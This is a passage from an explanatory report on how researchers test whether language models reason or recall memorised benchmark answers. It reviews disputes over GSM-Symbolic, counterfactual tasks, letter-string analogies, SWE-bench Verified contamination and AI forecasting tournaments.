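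Srivastava and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. By this standard GPT-4 solved 541 of the 5,000 problems, according to The Decoder's *Researchers identify a "reasoning gap" in large AI models*. They defined the reasoning gap as the percentage by which this stricter score fell below the ordinary score, and found gaps of 58% to 80%. They describe a gap of 100% as full memorisation and 0% as true reasoning.

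The measure can't support that reading, because a model that has memorised nothing can also show a large gap. If such a model has a 70% chance of solving any version of any problem, it will get all four versions right only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and its gap will be 66%. Real models solve some problems more reliably than others, which makes the gap from inconsistency smaller than this, but inconsistency must still account for some of the published gap. Comparing average accuracy on the old and new versions would have avoided the problem.

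The same researchers also report that some models gave the same wrong answers as MATH's answer key, which is a more direct sign of recall. One problem asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, which are −2 and 1, but the key lists only 1. The matches disappeared when the researchers tested corrected problems with new numbers. This evidence isn't conclusive for every problem, since a student who squares both sides of the equation above and divides by x + 2 will also lose the solution −2.

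*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the template method to GSM8K. The researchers took 100 test questions and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o scored 95% and 94.9%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Based on these results and others on harder versions, the researchers hypothesised that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

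If a model does worse when a question's numbers change than when its names change, it may be recognising the question and recalling a memorised answer, which is still correct with new names but wrong with new numbers. But the new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In a detailed critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise, so scores should vary between sets even if a model's ability is constant. When they compared each model's original and new scores separately, 21 of the 25 models showed no statistically significant difference, three did worse on the new versions, and one did better. Testing several unrelated models together gave weak evidence of a general drop.

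Two of those four significant results look doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues' results table lists identical GSM-Symbolic scores for Llama3-8B, the model that apparently improved, and its instruction-tuned version. It also lists identical scores for the two versions of Gemma-7B, whose base model was one of the three that got worse. These may be copying errors. The 21 other results don't show that those models were unaffected, because a test with only 100 original questions will often miss a real drop of 5 or 6 points.

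The critics also found that the new numbers were sometimes larger. In the paper's example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the program picks a total between 100 and 500. The critics used separate tests of addition to estimate that arithmetic errors on the larger numbers would, by themselves, lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points and Llama3-8B's by only 0.8 points. Phi-3.5-mini's score on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points.

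Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as an exact number, and found a significant difference for nearly all the models they examined. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a question will get it right every time, whatever names it uses, so variation in scores between versions is evidence that a model isn't reasoning. They also checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B wrote out, and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score dropped by 8.

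A fairer comparison would treat the original questions as one more set from the same templates and measure how unusual a model's score on them is. Gemma2-9B's score on the original questions is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which is hard to attribute to chance. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 standard deviations above, which is much less unusual.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows questions to differ in difficulty. They found a significant change in only 8. They also confirmed that numbers in the new questions tend to be larger, and when they adjusted for this, 4 of the 8 changes were no longer significant.

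The likely causes differed among the 8 models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to the computer. Gemma-2B's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, which may have helped it keep track of them. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. All the models they tested are small and old by 2026 standards, and an effect that loses statistical significance after an adjustment may still exist. Still, their results suggest that GSM-Symbolic found training-data effects in a few models rather than a general inability to reason.

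The most widely quoted result in the original paper comes from a further change, adding an irrelevant remark to each question. In one example, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Models often subtracted these five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% on these questions, and Phi-3-mini's dropped by more than 65%. However, a reader may reasonably assume that a detail in a word problem has a purpose, so the remarks added the auxiliary demand of guessing what the questioner meant.

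*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the replication used Claude to write 945 new ones. The full set reproduced the large drop. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were truly irrelevant, and on the 117 questions that passed, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and could have been chance. Another judge model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, so irrelevant remarks are hard to separate from ambiguous ones. The drop on this larger selection was also indistinguishable from zero.

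### Changing the story

A template can produce endless versions of a question, but they all need the same steps in the same order, so each is a semantic duplicate of the original. Zhang and colleagues use this point to argue for writing problems by hand. Programs that swap in new numbers produce only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, whereas a human writer can combine operations in a way that no existing question does.

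Other researchers keep the mathematics and rewrite the text around it. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 500 problems set between 1983 and 2023 in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and the 30 problems from 2024. Language models moved each problem into a new setting. For example, an equation in x and y became one about the growth rates of two plants. The researchers also made three damaged copies of each problem, one with typing errors and two with irrelevant text added. The answer stayed the same in every version.

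Models lost an average of 24.9% of their original score on the older problems and 11.8% on those from 2024. Huang and colleagues conclude that the older problems had leaked into training data. Comparing the two declines is useful because any difficulty added by the rewriting should affect both sets. But four of the 16 models solved none of the original 2024 problems, so the second average excludes them. Among the 12 models included in both averages, the decline on the older problems was about 20%, so the gap is smaller. The 2024 set also has only 30 problems, so one answer changes a model's score by more than 3 percentage points.

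ThinkBench's scoring also affects the size of the decline. Half of the new score comes from the worst result among the three damaged copies, so a model that makes occasional random mistakes will lose points even if nothing leaked. But a model that recognises a problem in its new setting can still give the memorised answer, which makes the decline too small.

| New questions | What changes | What stays the same |
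|---|---|---|
| MATH templates (Srivastava and colleagues) | Numbers, words and the answer | The method of solution |
| GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Names, numbers and usually the answer | The sentences around them and the order of the steps |
| ThinkBench (Huang and colleagues) | The setting, or typing errors and added text | The mathematics and the answer |
| GSM1k (Zhang and colleagues) | The whole problem | The style, the level and the usual number of steps |

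### When new questions expose inconsistency

By late 2026 the leading models could solve nearly any easy question on at least one try, but they were less reliable over repeated tries and small variations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture or reordering a list, and three close variants of each. Each model answered all 544 questions six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a task right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. By this estimate, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

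Memorised test items can't explain this gap. The researchers wrote the original questions themselves and had not published them, and models found the originals about as difficult as the variants. Failing one version of a task was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right for 80.5% of the tasks, and the figure would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four versions had been unrelated. The same effect inflates the reasoning gap on MATH, where a problem also counts as solved only if every version is right.

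A close variant can also be harder for models for reasons people don't notice. In one task about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, but only 11 to the other three versions combined. Reviewers had confirmed that all four versions had the same logic. A tester who had written only that variant might have mistaken the drop in accuracy for a sign of memorisation.

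Training data contributed to some of the mistakes. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known form of a riddle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Errors in visual perception were far more common, at 73%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the scores are lower than models would get on easy questions in general.

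### Whether to keep the questions secret

New questions stop being new once they are on the web, so Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of theirs. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether keeping a benchmark secret keeps it useful for longer. They studied 60 benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated when the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models was small compared with the uncertainty in those scores. By this measure, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation.

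Public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated, but only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference. Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination, because if every leading model learns to do a task well, their scores will converge even if the test is secret. The result gives a developer little reason to expect a private test to stay difficult, but it doesn't weaken the case for keeping tests secret to protect against recall.

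Who wrote the questions seemed to matter more. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age, but the comparison is uncertain because the groups differed in age overall. Templates made no clear difference. The most consistent predictors were age and size, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the measure itself. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty from the number of questions, so a larger test counts as less saturated even when the gap between models is the same.

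New questions are also hard to keep secret. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the companies' servers. They believed companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so a tester can't assume that a model trained since then has never seen it.

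## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A counterfactual task changes a rule that holds in nearly all the training examples, such as the use of base 10 in arithmetic. A model that keeps following the usual rule gets the answers wrong, so the task can expose a procedure that works only under that rule. New questions that keep the rule can't expose it, because the procedure still works on them.

### One task in two worlds

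Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting*, set out the method formally. They write a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

that gives each input in the set X its right output in the set Y. The subscript w stands for the "world", meaning the conditions under which someone does the task. For addition, w includes the number base. The default world has the conditions behind most examples in ordinary text, such as base 10, and a counterfactual world changes at least one of them. The tester states the world in the prompt, sets the same task in both worlds and compares the scores. If the two versions are equally hard, Wu and colleagues attribute a drop to overfitting, which here means that the model's procedure fits the default conditions too closely to work elsewhere.

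The sum 27 + 62, for example, has different answers in base 10 and base 9. In base 10, 7 + 2 makes 9 and 2 + 6 makes 8, so the answer is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, written as 10, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, so the solver writes another 0 and carries 1 into a new column, which gives 100. In base 10, the two numbers are 25 and 56, and their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base 9. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, since base 9 has no digit 9.

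This sum needs two carries in base 9 and none in base 10, so a test made up only of sums like it would be harder in base 9. With random digits the difference is small, because two digits produce a carry 44% of the time in base 9 and 45% in base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 could be considered harder because its sums have more digits on average.

A model may also fail because it has ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on which rule applies. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10. If a model answers such questions correctly but still gets the sums wrong, misreading is unlikely to be the main reason.

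Wu and colleagues needed the changed conditions only to be less common than the default, so they did not try to guarantee that the conditions were absent from the training data. One change numbers the items in a Python list from 1 instead of 0, as the programming languages MATLAB and R do. A model may have been trained on this kind of numbering, so the drop in its performance may understate how much it relies on familiar conditions. To be sure that a rule is new to a model, researchers have to invent the rule and train the model from scratch.

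### Eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, all from 2023. The table gives the scores of GPT-4, the strongest of the four. The researchers prompted it to think step by step, except when it wrote programs.

| Task | What changes | Default score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 becomes base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Work out what a program returns | Lists start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
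| Write a program | Lists start at 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order becomes one of five others | 76% | 66–70% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | Compass directions swap, rotate or shuffle | 98% | 9–71% |
| Write code that draws an object | The object is upside down or rotated | 86% | 47–52% |
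| Place fingers for a guitar chord | Some strings have a different tuning | 42.5% | 10–25.8% |
| Name a note in a famous melody | The melody is in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | The rule for the number on the cards is reversed | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4's score fell on every task, but the models usually stayed above chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some transferable skill as well as habits tied to the default conditions. The exception is chess, where a score of 53.6% on 400 openings under the changed rules is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to show any skill.

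Misreading does not explain most of GPT-4's drops in accuracy. It passed 90% of the comprehension checks in base 9 and all of those for chess and compass directions. But with the compass rotated 180 degrees, it placed all three objects correctly only 9% of the time. The weaker models often failed the checks. GPT-3.5 passed only 26% of them when list indexing started at 1, so its low score on the main task is weak evidence of whether it could have applied the rule.

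The results in other bases are better evidence of a training-data effect than the drop in base 9 alone. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common because programmers use them. When GPT-4 answered without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, against 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. It is hard to see why base 8 would be so much easier than base 9 unless the model had practised it more. GPT-4 also did best on the altered guitar tuning that musicians use most. (How probable the answer itself is can affect a score too, whatever the rule.)

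Worked examples removed much of the drop. After one example, GPT-4's score in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. Its score in base 9 reached 88.4% after 16 examples, still about 11 points below base 10. The model may have had a general procedure that it didn't use without a reminder, or it may have learned the changed task from the examples. In either case, a low score without examples doesn't show that the task was beyond the model's abilities.

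Wu and colleagues also note that longer numbers hurt GPT-4 less in base 10, which they take as a sign of memorisation. But any procedure that makes fewer errors per column would also lose less accuracy on longer sums. If GPT-4 made errors independently in each column, its scores on two-digit sums would imply 96% on four-digit sums in base 10 and 15% in base 9. It scored 83.4% and 14.6%. Accuracy in base 10 therefore fell more than this simple model predicts, so memorisation isn't needed to explain why it fell less than in base 9.

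Some changes also leave a way around the new rule. In the logic task, if researchers replace "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises false, a model could swap the word back, solve the familiar problem and give the right answer without reasoning from the false premises. The change to the melody task can instead add a step, because a musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it.

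Wu and colleagues expect people to cope with changed rules given enough time, but did not test any. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people also reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the logically correct answer. GPT-4's drop in performance on premises that contradict common sense might therefore resemble a human one, but a tester would need a human comparison group to find out.

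### The dispute over letter strings

In a long dispute over letter-string analogies, researchers tested people. In a typical problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. The problems use six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter one step forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter one step back, deleting a repeated letter, replacing a wrong letter, and sorting the letters.

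In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most of these problems. It also did well on other kinds of analogy, including number grids with a missing entry. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained to do so. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the number-grid results with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. Their replication shows that the result wasn't peculiar to GPT-3, but it can't show whether the result depended on training data, because they reused the original problems.

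In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3's training data might have included similar ones. They gave GPT-3 problems that used a shuffled alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q, because q follows r in this alphabet. A solver using the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s. In a harder version, the letter had to move two places instead of one, or the letters in the string were two places apart.

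GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change when the problems combined the shuffled alphabet with the two-place interval. It did well only at deleting and sorting, which need only the letters already in the string. When Hodel and West showed Webb these results, Webb expected the new problems to be much harder for people too. They then tested 121 undergraduates, whose scores stayed high. Their comprehension check for GPT-3 was lenient, however. It had to keep only 30% of its original accuracy on a simpler change, and it failed even this on one kind of problem.

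In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested analogical reasoning on the ordinary alphabet, on versions with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and on two alphabets made of symbols. Across all of these, people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar. GPT-4 nearly always passed the comprehension checks, which asked for the letter before or after a given one.

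The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new problems also require counting, which language models do badly. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and that trouble with this step, which is separate from analogical reasoning, could hide a real ability to reason by analogy. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. For comparison, 99 people solved problems with an interval of one place, and a separate group of 97 solved problems with an interval of two.

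GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, but with code its score was statistically indistinguishable from the human average. It wrote the code unprompted and used it to look up the letters' positions. In their 2024 preprint, Webb and colleagues had told ordinary GPT-4 to give only an answer but let the version with code reason at length, so the improvement might have come from the reasoning rather than the code. The 2025 paper adds two controls. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped, but it still did worse than people. When the researchers told the code-writing version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4. These controls leave little doubt that running code caused the improvement.

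The problems had been online since 2023, before this GPT-4 model's training cutoff. Webb and colleagues therefore tested the code-writing version on another shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same score, so recall of the published problems probably doesn't explain the result.

### Was counting the cause?

The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these problems with the right tool, but not that counting alone caused the original failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) points out, in answer to the preprint, that many of the problems need only the next or previous letter, which the solver can read from the alphabet printed in the prompt. A solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter to see which letter comes after it, and GPT-4 could name that next letter almost every time.

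Webb and colleagues found a more specific weakness in GPT-4, which was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The letters were at most two places apart in either direction. GPT-4 may have counted poorly, or it may have measured the distance in the ordinary alphabet, which is the habit the test targets. Only a breakdown of the wrong answers could separate these explanations.

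Code also let GPT-4 turn the shuffled alphabet into an ordinary number sequence. It replaced each letter with its position, counting from 0, so b f z t became 5 6 7 8. Webb and colleagues accept that this translates the problem into a familiar form, and argue that people solve hard problems in the same way. That is a reasonable defence of the model with its tool, since nobody told it to translate. But the alphabet was shuffled to remove familiar sequences, and the code restored one. A cleaner test would supply a list of which letter follows which, without converting the letters to numbers.

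GPT-4 also differed from people in some ways, despite the similar scores. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems at an interval of one and 30 of 60 at an interval of two. With so few problems, the 95% margin of error on its overall score is about 9 percentage points either way. It failed all 20 problems that required replacing a wrong letter, but 16 of those answers fitted a different, valid rule. In 9 of the 10 problems that required adding a letter two places on, it assumed the interval was one instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues also attribute this error to trouble with counting, but noticing the size of the interval is part of working out the rule, and so part of the analogy.

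Lewis and Mitchell also tested a change that involves no obvious counting. In the original number grids, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When they moved it to random positions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the new ones. GPT-4 correctly located the missing entry in all nine comprehension checks. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4 or people, so GPT-4 did not fail on every unusual version of the task. It seems to have relied on the answer being in its usual place. This is good evidence that counting doesn't explain every drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show what went wrong with the letter strings.

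*Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes components inside models that turn words or letters into abstract variables, continue the pattern in those variables, and then convert the result back. This finding gives some support to the original claim that models can reason abstractly. A model with these components could still fail on a shuffled alphabet if it used the ordinary alphabetical order at one of these stages.

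### Newer models

By 2026, the best model tested on the shuffled alphabet made almost no mistakes. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on 600 problems at each interval.

| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
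| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people in the study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% at an interval of two. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much, if at all, the strange alphabet lowered the models' scores. GPT-5.4 scored 99.2%, so any drop was less than one point. The missing comparison matters much more for GLM-5.3, whose low score could reflect the strange alphabet or a general difficulty with letter strings.

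The shuffled alphabet was also no longer new. Hodel and West had published it with their problems in 2023, and it was the only shuffled alphabet Long and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 may well be able to handle any alphabet, but showing this would require testing it on a newly shuffled one. Some of the low scores are doubtful too. At an interval of two, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of the wrong-letter problems right and GLM-5.3 got 7%, but Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem. GPT-4 with code had often found a valid alternative on problems of this type.

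Performance also drops in other changed-rule tests, especially when the new conditions contradict well-known facts. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) measures how well models answer questions from tables of false information. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, showed no drop when it only had to look up an entry, which shows that it could read the false entries. The drop was 10.1 points on harder questions and 18.9 on the hardest, which required combining tables or longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that models fall back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. Stronger models had smaller drops, but the drops did not disappear.

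Training that rewards correct answers doesn't necessarily remove the habit either. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.8% on ordinary questions but only 41.2% when the rules contradicted known facts. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The researchers attribute these drops to recitation of memorised knowledge, and found examples of it in the models' written reasoning. The size of the effect is less certain, because the changed questions may also have been harder.

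These studies don't repeat the eleven tasks from 2023, so they can't show whether the drop in base 9, for example, has disappeared. But they suggest that conclusions about GPT-4 from that period no longer describe the best models. Lewis and Mitchell have narrowed their claim. The title of the version they published in a journal in February 2025 refers only to "GPT Models", according to the Santa Fe Institute's announcement.

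### Designing a fair test

A comprehension check needs to cover the part of the rule that the task uses. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet but could not reliably say how far apart two letters were. Passing the next-letter check is therefore good evidence that a model understands the rule well enough for problems with an interval of one, but not for those with an interval of two. The check should also be easier than the task itself. Wu and colleagues could not fully achieve this for lists indexed from 1, because their check required the model to trace a short program without executing it.

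The tester should state the rule in the original condition too. Lewis and Mitchell printed an alphabet and called it fictional even when it was the ordinary one. Because both conditions had the same unusual wording, the wording alone could not explain a lower score on the shuffled alphabets.

Testing people on both versions shows whether the changed one is harder for solvers who understand the rule. Because people and the model may not be equally good at the original task, it is best to compare how far each one's score drops. The instructions matter too. Hodel and West gave their students an extra example with the shuffled alphabet, and those students did well at an interval of two. Webb and colleagues used the same problems at that interval but gave an example without the shuffled alphabet, and their participants averaged 51.5%. A model could therefore match Webb's participants but score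 well below Hodel and West's students.

Comparing models with people also doesn't help if people do too badly. Lewis and Mitchell made some problems harder by adding a step, such as applying a rule about letters to numbers. Human accuracy fell to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%, which left much less room for a difference between them. By contrast, *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children easily applied what they knew to unfamiliar material but the models did not. Such a result can be informative because a change that children can handle is unlikely to be hard in itself.

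For each suspected auxiliary demand, the tester can add a version of the task that removes only that demand. If counting might be causing the errors, the prompt could list the letter two places after each letter. If the unfamiliar answer format might be causing them, the scorer could accept any format. The original task needs the same help, since the help might raise both scores equally and leave the drop in score between them unchanged. If the drop shrinks only when the help also turns the problem back into a familiar one, as code did with the letter strings, the tester still can't tell a missing skill from a habit tied to the usual conditions.

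## Using events, code and problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training ended. Testers can therefore rule out recall without searching the training data. They can use programming problems published after the model's knowledge cutoff, future events or theorems that nobody has yet proved.

A high score on material newer than the model can still have explanations other than general competence. Problems from last week's programming contest may need only a standard algorithm, and they probably resemble problems from earlier contests. A model with a search tool can look up the answer, and a coding agent asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the software.

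New publications can also contain old material. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured how well 80 models predicted 7,000 samples of text published shortly before their July 2026 test. They used each model's predictions to compress the text and reported the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model in their main results, compressed English fiction to 9.17% and C++ code to 3.16%. Code is more repetitive than fiction, but programmers also copy a lot of it from older projects. Tan and colleagues warn that recent publication is not enough to make a test clean.

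The stated cutoff may also be wrong. It may apply only to the main training run, while later stages use newer material, and a company can update a model on its own servers without changing the name. It is safer to use questions written after the release of a downloadable model, because its parameters can't change after the tester has saved them. (Some researchers instead train a model only on old text, so that they control the cutoff themselves.)

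### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could do real programming work. Its 500 problems come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, and the original fixes are public. A model gets the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, then has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the change works and nothing else has broken.

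OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. The company first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One task came from Django, a package for building websites. Its hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and correctly suggested that Django had added it around version 4.1.

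OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the human fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A judge model graded how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not told the other model too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

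Two of those examples are good evidence of recall. GPT-5.2 was given part of a task description and produced the exact fix, including a condition about passwords that wasn't in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and reproduced details of the description and the corrected line of code.

The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package, almost word for word. But the fix was to delete those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and a model attempting the task would see them anyway. Claude had evidently memorised part of the project, but it could read in the prompt that the change stopped the behaviour those lines produced.

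OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not estimate how many of the 500 tasks were affected or how much the leak had raised any model's score.

Flawed tests made the scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and others checked features that the description had left out. In one task, the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", but the description did not give that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

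The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The record had risen by 6 percentage points (30 tasks) in six months, so a little leaked knowledge could account for much of the gain. A model that uses a name that isn't in the task description may have seen the fix, but it may also have learned the name from a later version of the software. That knowledge would help a working programmer, but it gives the model an unfair advantage on the test.

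OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When models were questioned about it in the same way, they showed fewer and milder signs of contamination, and none reproduced a complete fix.

### When newer coding problems are harder

Another approach is to keep adding problems and record when each one appeared. A tester can then compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Tan and colleagues describe LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects recently released programming problems, and cite comparisons across training cutoffs that found signs of memorisation in code and mathematics. Lower accuracy after the cutoff may mean that the model had memorised solutions to some of the older problems, or only that the newer problems are harder.

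Testing a second model with a later cutoff can help explain a drop in scores on newer problems. If both models start to do worse on problems from the same date, the problems probably became harder. If each does worse only on problems released after its own cutoff, leakage is more likely. The drop may be gradual, because a problem released a week before the cutoff will have fewer solutions online than one released years earlier. Newer tasks may also use software the model has never encountered. Failing them is weak evidence about general programming ability, because a programmer who missed the latest update would have the same trouble.

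### Forecasting events that have not happened

Even the tester doesn't know the answers to forecasting questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems give probabilities for future events, and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter.

Bots can search the news because no article can report the outcome yet. They could still copy someone else's forecast, so Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from them. It also picked the team of ten bots for the main comparison by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. Otherwise, bots that had been lucky on the shared questions would have been more likely to be chosen.

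In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professional team beat the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026. The lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a true lead of about 6 points for either team would also be compatible with the data. Even so, the bots had clearly closed most of the previous year's gap, and they could not have done it by memorising outcomes.

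The result applies to complete systems rather than to language models alone, since a typical bot combines a model with news searches and sometimes averages several models. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

A bot can also score well by copying a good forecast. ForecastBench, another forecasting test, includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price, which is an estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse on these questions than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for testing so many forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. On the market questions, a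 system could come close to those people by repeating the price. This objection doesn't apply to questions that come without a price.

### Leaks in tests on past events

Waiting for events takes months, so some testers use questions about the past and have the model answer as if it were an earlier date. Information about the outcome can then leak in several ways. The outcome may be in the training data if the real cutoff is later than the stated one. A search may return an article written after the event, or an older page that someone has since updated. Even a list of headlines can reveal the outcome if the search engine ranks stories by how important they later became. Question writers may also choose topics because they know what happened.

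FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, looked for such leaks in a test of Claude Opus 5. It found no terms in a sample of the model's search queries that became relevant only after the questions' dates. Most of the successes it examined were correct predictions that something would not happen by a deadline, which the company attributed to good research. However, a bot that always predicts little change will also get many of these questions right, so a fair test should compare the model with such a bot.

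Claude Opus 5's training ended closer to the events than that of some competitors. FutureSearch could not rule out that this helped the model even without knowing any outcomes, because it knew more about recent news and could search more effectively. The compared models' training cutoffs ranged from June 2025 to May 2026, so a model with a later cutoff may win even if it is no better at forecasting.

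### Problems that nobody has solved

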